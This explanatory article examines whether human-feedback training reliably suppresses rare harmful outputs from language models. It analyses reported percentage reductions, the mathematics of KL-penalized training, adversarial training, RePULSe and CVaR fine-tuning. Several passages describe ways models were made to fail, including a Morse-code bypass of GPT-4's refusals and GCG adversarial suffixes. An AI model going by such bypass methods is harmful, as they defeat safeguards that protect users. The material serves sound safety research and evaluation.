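# How reliable human-feedback training is for suppressing rare harmful outputs

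## What does a reported percentage reduction in disallowed outputs measure?

Human-feedback training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fine-tunes a language model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word (strictly, a word fragment) from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Companies first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and then apply RLHF. Developers use RLHF to make models more helpful and to suppress disallowed outputs, meaning those that their content policy forbids, such as instructions for making a bomb or encouragement to self-harm. They often report the result as a percentage reduction in disallowed outputs.

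The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's 2023 document on the model's risks and safeguards, compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on three measures. GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82% lower. It answered sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 sentence snippets from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so these figures do not describe current models. This style of reporting has lasted, though, and the 82% figure is a useful example of it.

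A percentage reduction matters most when someone uses it to argue that a model is fit for release. The formal version of that argument is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its reviewers need to know how often, and how badly, the model will still fail once large numbers of people use it. An 82% reduction is evidence on that question, but answering it requires several other numbers.

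### How raters' judgements reach the model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in three steps. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI described the same sequence for GPT-4.

A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a separate model, called a reward model, that gives any output a numerical score predicting how much the raters would like it.

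The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No human needs to read these answers. Because the reward model only approximates the raters, a language model optimized too strongly for its score will end up producing text that scores well because of the reward model's errors. The researchers therefore added a KL penalty, a training term that discourages the model from moving away from its starting output distribution (here, the one it had after the demonstrations).

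The procedure trains a model towards whatever the raters reward and has no separate definition of harm. OpenAI built a content policy into GPT-4's behaviour by instructing its contractors to reward refusals to certain classes of prompts. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters during training to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user requested something potentially harmful. Both models were trained on human feedback, but towards quite different targets.

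### Base rate and prompt set

A failure rate is the share of outputs that are disallowed or harmful, for a stated set of prompts, sampling method and grader (the person, classifier or language model that decides what counts as a failure). A relative reduction is the fall in that rate divided by the earlier rate. A fall from 5% to 0.9% is a relative reduction of 82%, and so is a fall from 50% to 9% or from 0.05% to 0.009%. The resulting failure rates are 9 outputs in 1,000, 90 in 1,000, and about 1 in 11,000, respectively.

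OpenAI did not state the two rates behind its 82% reduction. The system card has a bar chart of "incorrect behavior rate" for GPT-4 and two earlier models, but the bars have no values and the axis runs up to 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the same comparison. Readers can only estimate the rates from the chart, and rough estimates are not a satisfactory basis for a safety argument.

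The toxicity result is much better reported because both rates are given. Readers can calculate from them a relative reduction of 89% and an absolute reduction of 5.75 percentage points. Only the remaining rate, about 7 toxic outputs per 1,000 on this test, describes the model that OpenAI released.

The 29% is harder to use than either, because it measures growth in good answers and leaves the reader to infer the change in bad ones. Suppose GPT-3.5 had complied with policy on 60% of the sensitive prompts. An increase of 29% brings that to about 77%, and failures fall from 40% to 23%, a cut of less than half. Suppose instead that GPT-3.5 had complied on 75%. The same 29% now means about 97% compliance, and failures fall by 87%. (Both starting points are invented.)

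OpenAI measured the 82% reduction on what it called "a challenging set of prompts", written to draw out unsafe or sensitive answers. Using hard prompts is sensible because ordinary requests produce so few disallowed outputs that a test of normal size would hardly distinguish two models. But the failure rate on hard prompts differs from the rate in ordinary use, and the relative reduction may not carry over either. Training might work much better on blatant requests than on oblique ones, in which case the figure depends on how many of each the test contains.

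### What caused the fall

The comparison cannot show that the raters caused the 82% reduction, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in too many other ways.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have different base models, and OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, training data or training method. OpenAI also filtered sexual text out of the data for GPT-4's first stage of training. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward from a classifier that checked refusals against written rules. It collected prompts from red teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws), had models write more, and added synthetic demonstrations of the refusal style it wanted. GPT-3.5 was also trained with human feedback, since the GPT-4 system card lists the comparison models as "GPT-3.5 RLHF" and "GPT-3.5 Turbo RLHF". The 82% reduction therefore compares a newer safety process on a newer model with an older safety process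 on an older model. Human raters' feedback could account for most of the improvement or rather little of it.

Someone deciding whether to deploy GPT-4 cares how the finished model behaves and doesn't need to know what caused the reduction. The cause matters when someone uses the figure as evidence about the method, for instance to argue that another round of human feedback will produce the same reduction in the next model or for some other harm.

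Ouyang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, because InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture and a starting point, so differences between them come from the fine-tuning. On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, presumably because it had become better at following instructions.

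The experiment shows that a reduction can depend on one sentence in the prompt. It does not show that 25% is the true effect of human feedback and 82% is exaggerated, because the raters were rewarding different things. The researchers also found that the version trained on demonstrations alone was the least toxic of all, but its answers were the least preferred and may have been very short or degenerate.

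Raters in that study also marked whether outputs contained sexual or violent content, encouraged violence or self-harm, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, these problems appeared too rarely for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between the models. They could measure a change in more common faults, such as made-up facts, but not in these rarer ones, which a safety reviewer would ask about first.

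### Severity, and how a total can hide it

A single percentage also combines very different kinds of failures. In an invented example, a developer tests a model before and after training and finds the same percentage reduction as GPT-4's. Most of the model's failures are mild, and a few are severe.

| | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common failures | 4.95% | 0.85% | 83% |
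| Rare severe failures | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0% |
| All failures | 5.00% | 0.90% | 82% |
| Severe share of all failures | 1.0% | 5.6% | – |

If training cuts total failures on 10,000 prompts from 500 to 90 but leaves the number of severe failures at 5, the developer can truthfully announce an 82% reduction even though severe failures are as frequent as before. Severe failures make up a larger share of the total only because there are fewer of the others.

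The headline reduction also depends very little on what happens in the severe row. If training had eliminated the severe failures, the total would have been 0.85% and the reduction 83%. If it had doubled them, the total would have been 0.95% and the reduction 81%. These two reductions and the headline figure are within two points of each other, despite very different outcomes for the failures that matter most, and chance variation between test runs could easily exceed a gap of that size.

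Nothing published suggests that this happened with GPT-4. The worst failures may instead have fallen faster than the rest, since OpenAI aimed its tests and training at content areas it had identified as high risk. The 82% is compatible with either outcome. A developer can show which happened by reporting each kind of failure separately.

### A later case: ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The update covered conversations involving suicide or self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, or signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI measured the change using estimates from real traffic, ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists, and automated tests on more than 1,000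 difficult conversations per area.

| Area | Estimated share of messages | Reduction in real traffic | Reduction by clinicians' ratings | Failure rate in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 73% to 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 3% |

The automated test results correspond to relative reductions of 89%, 61% and 94%. For psychosis and mania, the reduction from the same update is therefore 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the column. These figures can all be correct because the comparisons differ. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The prompts and graders also differ. The range "65% to 80%" comes from only one column.

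OpenAI chose the automated test cases because they were likely to produce a bad response, and warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It noted that conversations of this kind are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot, and that any system for finding them has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. It also reported that the clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements.

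For its traffic estimates, OpenAI reported the reduction and how common the conversations were, but not the failure rate within them before or after the update. It also credited the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to both the improved model and "additional safeguards", so, as with GPT-4, the reduction can't be attributed to a single cause.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) breaks the results down by category, and the gains are very uneven. Between the August and October versions, failures on prompts seeking self-harm instructions fell from 19.5% to 11.0%, a relative reduction of 44%. Failures on threatening hate speech barely fell, from 22.0% to 20.9%. Failures on extremism rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.5%, but OpenAI gave no sample sizes, so this rise may be noise. The largest improvements by far were on the new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI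 had built its tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so some of that improvement may come from selection. If a tester picks prompts because the old model failed on them, a new model that fails just as often overall, but on different prompts, will still score higher.

Reporting has been inconsistent since then. Recent system cards give failure rates by category, but OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long, difficult conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, without giving the rates before or after. A success rate can grow by half only if it started at two-thirds or lower, so the earlier system had failed on at least a third of those hard suicide and self-harm cases.

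### The tail has two directions

All these tests concern failures that happen often enough to be counted. The tail consists of failures too improbable to expect in an ordinary test. A failure can be improbable for two reasons, which call for different kinds of searching.

Some harmful outputs are rare because the prompts that produce them are unusual. OpenAI recorded a case in which GPT-4 refused certain image requests in English but permitted the same requests in Morse code. Hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in Morse code, so a test made of typical prompts would miss this, yet a user who does may well get the disallowed result more often than not. Other harmful outputs are rare even though the prompt is ordinary. A language model samples its words, so the same question can get a proper answer thousands of times and a harmful one once.

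The same overall failure rate can come from frequent failures on a few prompts or rare failures on every prompt. One model might fail half the time on one prompt in every thousand and never on the others, while another fails with probability 0.05% on every prompt. Both have an overall failure rate of 0.05%, so a test that samples prompts at random and draws one output for each will, on average, find the same number of failures in both. But someone who discovers a bad prompt for the first model can produce failures at will and tell others how. Nobody can reliably make the second model fail on the first try, but every user is exposed to its failures, and a patient user can keep asking until one occurs. A tester needs a wide variety of prompts to find the first weakness and many repetitions of the same prompts to find the second.

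In either case, the expected number of failures is the number of prompts multiplied by the failure rate. At a rate of 0.05%, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce 0.5 failures on average. Deployed models can receive far more prompts than that. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimated that October, that is about nine million messages a week. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain, on average, 0.5 of them.

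The number of the nine million who get a bad response depends on the failure rate, which OpenAI did not publish. If the rate was 10% before the update, a 65% reduction would cut the weekly total from 900,000 to 315,000. If it was 0.1%, the total would fall from 9,000 to 3,150. The reduction is worth having in both cases, but the number remaining differs by a factor of a hundred. Traffic has probably grown since then. Chatterji and colleagues put the service at 700 million weekly users, and an OpenAI product head has since given a figure of 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

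## How does human-feedback training act on outputs that are already rare?

The percentage reduction in common failures can help estimate the reduction in rare ones only if training affects both in roughly the same way. The mathematics of an ideal training run gives some reason to expect this. Real runs fall short of the ideal because they learn from the outputs the model produces during training, and a rare output seldom appears among them.

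### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of an output $y$ before reinforcement learning, $p(y)$ its probability afterwards, and $r(y)$ the score that the reward model gives it. The aim of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is to find the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

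$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over outputs drawn from $p$, so the first term is the average reward. The KL term is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in the KL term.

The best possible $p$ has a simple form. Define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the whole objective becomes

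$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Training cannot change $Z$, which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The remaining KL term is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, give the same derivation, which they take from earlier work.

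In words, ideal training multiplies the old probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Dividing the result for a bad output by the result for a good one removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(\text{bad})}{p^*(\text{good})}=\frac{p_0(\text{bad})}{p_0(\text{good})}\;e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$$

The gap is the good output's reward minus the bad output's. If all bad outputs share one score and all good outputs share another, the same factor multiplies the overall odds of failure, which are the probability of a failure divided by the probability of no failure. The factor is positive for any finite gap, so ideal training shrinks these odds but never brings them to zero.

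The table shows the gap that an ideal run needs if the model starts with a failure rate of 5%.

| Failure rate after training | Odds multiplied by | Reward gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.17 | 1.76β |
| 0.1% | 0.019 | 3.96β |
| 0.01% | 0.0019 | 6.27β |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000019 | 10.9β |

In the earlier invented example, an 82% reduction in failures, from 5% to 0.9%, requires a gap of 1.76β. Reaching one in a million from the same 5% requires a gap about six times as wide. Once failures are rare, each further tenfold cut requires another 2.3β. A developer could lower β instead of widening the gap, but that weakens the protection against the reward model's errors.

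The factor by which ideal training multiplies a bad output's probability does not include that output's starting probability. This is the best theoretical argument for assuming that a measured percentage reduction also applies to rare failures. If the reward model scores a one-in-a-million failure as far below good answers as it scores common failures, ideal training cuts both by about the same proportion, and the developer can measure that proportion on the common ones.

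The argument depends on the gap being equal, though. An output that scores the same as good answers has a gap of zero, so its odds against them do not change, however harmful it is. Because the factor is exponential, even a small group of such outputs can make up most of the failures that remain. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are failures, and that the reward model scores 99.9% of those failures 10.9β below good answers but scores the other 0.1% the same as good answers. Ideal training reduces the first group to about one in a million. The second group rises from 50 to about 53 per million, because it gains a share of the probability that the first group loses, and it now accounts for almost all the remaining failures.

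Zhao and colleagues point out that $p^*$ gives the highest attainable score on the training objective, and no other distribution with that score has fewer failures. Any model that fails less often than $p^*$ must therefore score lower, either because its average reward is lower or because it has moved further from the starting model. A developer can still decide that fewer failures are worth the lower score, but ordinary training will not lead to such a model.

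### Why rare outputs get few direct penalties

Nobody can compute $p^*$ for a real language model, since that would mean scoring every possible text. Training approaches it in small steps. The standard family of methods, called policy-gradient methods, follows this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), $D$ for the set of training prompts, $x$ for a prompt and $J$ for the average reward. The baseline $b$ is typically an estimate of the average reward. Changing the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes output $y$ more probable.

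The algorithm estimates this average by sampling outputs from the current model. It then raises the probability of outputs that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward first. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, refines the calculation but also samples from the model being trained.

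A bad output receives a direct penalty only when the model produces it during training. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance that 100,000 samples contain no failure is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the chance of seeing no such failure would be about 97%. Even if the reward model would have scored the failure extremely low, in most runs it would never have received it.

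Training is also subject to diminishing returns long before failures disappear from the samples. Consider a model with only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, and a single parameter that sets the log of the odds between them. If the bad output has probability $p$, the gradient on that parameter has size

$$p(1-p)\times\text{gap}$$

As $p$ falls, so does the gradient. With small steps of a fixed size and no KL penalty, going from 5% to one in a million takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps as going from 5% to 0.9%. A KL penalty does not help, because its gradient has the same factor of $p(1-p)$. Language models have billions of parameters, and the usual training software rescales the steps, so this ratio is not a forecast for any real system. But the shrinking gradient shows why failures can fall steeply at first and then hardly move, even with a perfectly accurate reward.

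Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, so it doesn't need to sample failures during training, but the data set must already include them. Zhao and colleagues note that such methods may not generalize to bad outputs that the data set lacks or barely covers.

### How unsampled outputs can still become less likely

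Zhao and colleagues identify two indirect ways that training can still lower the probability of an output that never appears in the samples.

One route is generalization. A language model uses the same parameters to produce all its outputs, so a change that makes one insult less likely will usually make similar insults less likely too. Generalization must account for most of the suppression in any successful training run, because a run can sample only a negligible share of the possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of just 20 fragments. Generalization is also why a trained model can refuse a harmful request that did not appear in its training.

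A side result from Zhao and colleagues fits this account. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of every output that scored below a cut-off. In preliminary tests, a cut-off that also caught moderately bad outputs reduced the very worst outputs more than one that caught only the very worst. They suspect this is because moderately bad outputs are more common, so training samples and penalizes more of them, and the effect generalizes to worse outputs that resemble them.

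Training can also suppress harmful outputs indirectly, because probabilities sum to one. When good outputs become more probable, all other outputs must become less probable in total. This works well early on, while good outputs still have a lot of probability to gain. Once 99.99% of outputs are good, the rest have only 0.01% left to lose. The effect also isn't specific to harmful outputs. If training penalizes a dull but harmless answer, some of the probability that answer loses may go to a harmful answer that was never sampled during training.

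Optimists and sceptics about rare failures should disagree mainly about how far these indirect routes reach. If the rare failures are unusual wordings of common ones, penalties on the common failures will probably suppress them too, and sampling the rare ones directly matters little. Those penalties don't help with a failure that has little in common with anything in the samples. Which case applies depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar, and we can't determine that from the gradient formula. An experiment can at least test whether the indirect routes leave failures that direct penalties would have removed.

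### Adversarial training: searching for the prompts

Developers can respond to the sampling problem by making failures common during training. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the system fails, and the developer then trains the system on those inputs. OpenAI used red teamers' prompts for a similar purpose with GPT-4.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to reach very high reliability through adversarial training. A language model continued stories, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors, some using a software tool, looked for harmful continuations that the classifier wrongly accepted, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found. After training, the average time a contractor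 needed to find another such case rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Finding a failure therefore took about twice as long, but still less than an hour on average. The researchers trained the classifier rather than the language model, so their result is indirect evidence about human-feedback training.

Later work automated the search for prompts that provoke failures. Zhao and colleagues describe work that trains a second language model to write these prompts and work that uses the target model's gradients to construct them. Adversarial training then samples the target model's answers to the prompts and penalizes the bad ones.

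How well adversarial prompting works depends on how the model's failures are distributed across prompts. The two invented models described earlier both have an overall failure rate of 0.05%. If the failures are concentrated on a few prompts, an adversary who finds one of those prompts gets a failure in half the samples, and training can then proceed as it would for any common fault. If they are spread evenly over all prompts, no choice of prompt helps, and a developer who samples in the usual way still needs about 2,000 answers to find each failure.

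### RePULSe: searching for the outputs

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences") for that second situation. It uses a second language model to find bad answers to a fixed prompt.

The method starts from a target distribution that favours low-scoring outputs:

$$\sigma(y)\;\propto\;p_\theta(y)\,e^{-\lambda r(y)}$$

The reward here has the opposite sign from the one in $p^*$, and λ controls how strongly the target is weighted toward low scores. Because the formula still includes $p_\theta(y)$, the target puts most of its weight on bad outputs that the current model is relatively likely to produce, and little on text that the model would almost never write.

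Drawing directly from σ is impractical, so the researchers train the second model, the proposal, to imitate it. At each step the proposal generates several outputs for a prompt. The algorithm then weights each output to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, and pushes down the main model's probability of the outputs in proportion to those weights. The full update to the main model is

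$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary policy-gradient training, and the second adds suppression with strength $c$. The researchers generally got the best results with $c$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values hurt average performance too much, and lower values did little to reduce the failures. They update the proposal throughout training because its target changes as the main model improves, and they train it with a method that favours covering many kinds of bad output over settling on one.

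An earlier version of the extra term applied the usual reward-minus-baseline rule to the bad samples, with their average reward as the baseline. Half-bad outputs scored above this baseline, so training made them more probable, and the model soon learned to produce low-scoring text. The final version makes every sample from the target less probable.

#### The toy experiment

In the first experiment, the researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its output to two tokens (word fragments). A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained anything on a short list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output by adding up the probabilities of all of them, rather than estimating it from a sample.

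Two standard methods, PPO and RLOO (a version of the basic policy gradient), cut the probability of a bad output quickly at the start of training and then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and reached a much lower level. The average reward, estimated from 500 samples, was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer who watched only that average could not have told the models apart.

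This is direct evidence that the indirect routes can leave behind bad outputs that could have been removed. Standard training left more of them than necessary, even though the bad outputs here shared a few words and so were very easy to generalize over.

The setting was also unnatural because it had no KL penalty. The main model produced phrases such as "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier rated as harmless but which are useless as answers. Adding a strong KL penalty made the outputs normal again ("good man", "college professor"). With that penalty, RePULSe still left fewer bad outputs than basic policy-gradient training with extra penalties for low scores, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

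#### The larger experiments

The researchers then trained two small chat models on 20,000 full prompts, a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. They defined a bad output as one that scored below a very low threshold on the reward model.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | about 1 billion |
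| Maximum output, in word fragments | 20 | 100 |
| Usual range of reward | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| KL penalty strength, β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test prompts × outputs per prompt | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 | 5 |

Each method can be tuned to trade average return against failures, so the researchers compared the best combinations each could reach. In the first setting, RePULSe left fewer bad outputs for a given average return where failure probabilities were low. In the second, it improved the trade-off more generally. The comparison included methods that penalize low scores more heavily, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad samples from the main model instead of the learned proposal. RePULSe's advantage therefore seems to come at least partly from the learned proposal, not just from penalizing bad outputs more heavily.

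The tests are too small to measure very low failure rates. Each trained model in the second setting produced 10,000 test outputs, so one bad output represents a rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.002% in the first setting. The experiments show an improvement among failures that occur perhaps once in thousands of outputs, and any claim about one-in-a-million failures would be an extrapolation. They also measured failure with the same reward model that guided the training, whereas the toy experiment used a word list. If that model gives a harmful output a good score, RePULSe will not search for it and the test will not count it.

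RePULSe uses roughly twice as much computation per step because it needs samples from two models. To account for this, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, so the main model received half as many updates under RePULSe. RePULSe still performed better than the other methods, but the researchers caution that this probably depended on training having nearly converged. With weaker KL penalties, where there was more left to learn, RePULSe performed better than standard methods that made the same number of passes through the data, but much worse than standard methods that made twice as many.

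The method has two further drawbacks for a company. The proposal is a model trained to give harmful answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if somebody stole or leaked it. Rare failures also matter most in models that are already well behaved, but Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder when it starts from such a model, because the proposal then has few failures to learn from.

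#### The adversarial tests

The researchers also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to build a string of text that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely when added to a prompt. They ran the attack for 250 steps on each of ten harmful requests, then drew 1,000 outputs from each attacked prompt. They counted an attack as successful if at least one output fell below the bad-output threshold.

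This test is demanding because an attack that raises the failure probability to only one in a thousand still succeeds about 63% of the time. Models trained with RePULSe appeared to resist more of the attacks than those trained by standard methods, although they had not been trained on GCG prompts. With only ten requests, each success changes a model's result by ten percentage points, and the researchers describe the finding as suggesting "some benefit".

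### Why an average gives rare failures so little weight

Standard training maximizes average reward, and a very rare failure barely changes that average. The toy experiment's nearly equal rewards point to this problem, which better sampling alone does not solve.

In the earlier example, a model starts with a 5% failure rate and would reach one in a million under ideal training. When its failure rate has fallen to 0.9%, training has already achieved 85% of the possible improvement in the objective, which combines reward and the KL penalty. At 0.01%, it has achieved 99.93%, though the model still fails a hundred times as often as the ideal one. These figures assume that only the split between good and bad outputs changes. A developer tracking the objective could reasonably conclude that training had finished.

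In principle, a rare disaster can noticeably affect the average reward. If a reward model scored a catastrophic answer at minus one million, a one-in-a-million chance of that answer would lower the average by one point. The reward models in the experiments above have a far narrower range. On a scale from −7 to 7, eliminating a one-in-a-million failure can raise the average by at most 0.000014. Even an enormous penalty would have no direct effect in the many runs that never sampled the failure.

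A separate cap on harm does not necessarily help. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods, such as Safe RLHF, that maximize reward while limiting the expected harmfulness of the model's outputs. Expected harmfulness is also an average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a safe answer scores −1 for harm, a severely harmful one scores 10, and the average must not exceed zero. The model can then give one severely harmful answer in every 11 outputs. If the scale instead starts at zero, safe answers can no longer cancel out harmful ones, but a cap of 0.01 still permits one severely harmful answer in every thousand.

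#### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure long used in finance, averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, so good outcomes outside that fraction cannot offset the bad ones. The fraction is called the risk level, α. If 95 of 100 outputs score 1 and five score −9, the ordinary average is 0.5, which looks acceptable. At α = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the worst five, or −9. At α = 0.1, it is the average of the worst ten, or −4, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

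Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to human-feedback training in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*. Their method ranks sampled outputs by reward and learns from the lowest-scoring ones. They tested it on GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in three text-generation tasks, and reported that the resulting models handled negative or toxic prompts more cautiously and also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. If that held generally, improving the worst outputs would not require sacrificing average performance.

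Liu and colleagues retrained the method at several risk levels and found a less uniform picture. They also proposed a single model that takes α as an extra input, so that an operator can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. Their algorithm rewrites CVaR as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

where $Z$ is the reward after the KL penalty. The number η acts as the boundary of the worst fraction. Outputs above it add nothing to the averaged term, while those below it count 1/α times as heavily as they would in an ordinary average. A small network learns to predict η for each prompt and risk level as training goes on.

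The table compares two versions of the earlier method that Liu and colleagues retrained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. One version learned from the worst 10% of outcomes and the other from the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Trained on worst 10%: score on worst 20% | Trained on worst 10%: score on worst 80% | Trained on worst 90%: score on worst 20% | Trained on worst 90%: score on worst 80% |
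|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 9.14 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst outcomes improved the worst outcomes in all three tasks, often by a lot. For harmful and toxic text, it also slightly improved the broader score, in line with Chaudhary and colleagues' claim. For film reviews, it lowered the broader score from 0.89 to 0.79, but scores in that task varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the drop could be noise.

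The single adjustable model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each risk level. On avoiding harmful answers, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20% and 9.19 on the worst 80%. It added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time. A separate language model used as a judge preferred the single-risk-level models' answers in 52% to 56% of comparisons on the harmfulness task.

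Liu and colleagues also report results for the larger Pythia-2.8B, but these are hard to accept as independent confirmation. On the harmfulness task, all 20 scores for the five fixed-risk models are exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M scores. The differences on the other two tasks are also constant, at 0.01 and 0.005. Separate training runs on a model 40 times the size would not normally produce this pattern, and the researchers do not explain it. The main comparisons also rely on the same kind of automated scores that guided the training, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would be a valuable check.

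These results concern the worst tenth or fifth of outputs. The smallest risk level (α) used in training was 0.1, and the algorithm drew 32 outputs per prompt, so only about three counted as the worst. At that level, a one-in-a-million failure has ten times the weight it has in an ordinary average, which is still almost nothing. To concentrate on such failures, a developer would need an α near 0.000001 and would have to discard 999,999 of every million ordinary samples. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to CVaR methods in general, and they consider Chaudhary and colleagues' method close to their own baseline that samples from the main model. They note that samples from a target like the one in RePULSe could be used to estimate CVaR, but they did not train a model this way.

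## What happens when raters or the reward model misjudge rare cases?

Ideal training multiplies the odds of a failure by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between good and bad outputs. A developer chooses β, but the gap comes from raters' comparisons. If a rare kind of failure earns the same reward as a good output, neither better sampling nor longer training will suppress it.

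Raters can disagree about which output is worse. They can also agree and be wrong because they can't see the harm. Even if their judgements are sound, the reward model can mis-score text unlike anything they compared. These errors affect the gap differently and need different remedies.

### How comparisons become a reward

Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

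$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. As Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show, the training gradient for a pair is proportional to the predicted preference frequency minus the actual one, so the scores stop moving when the two match. If raters prefer the safe output with frequency $a$, solving for the score difference gives

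$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

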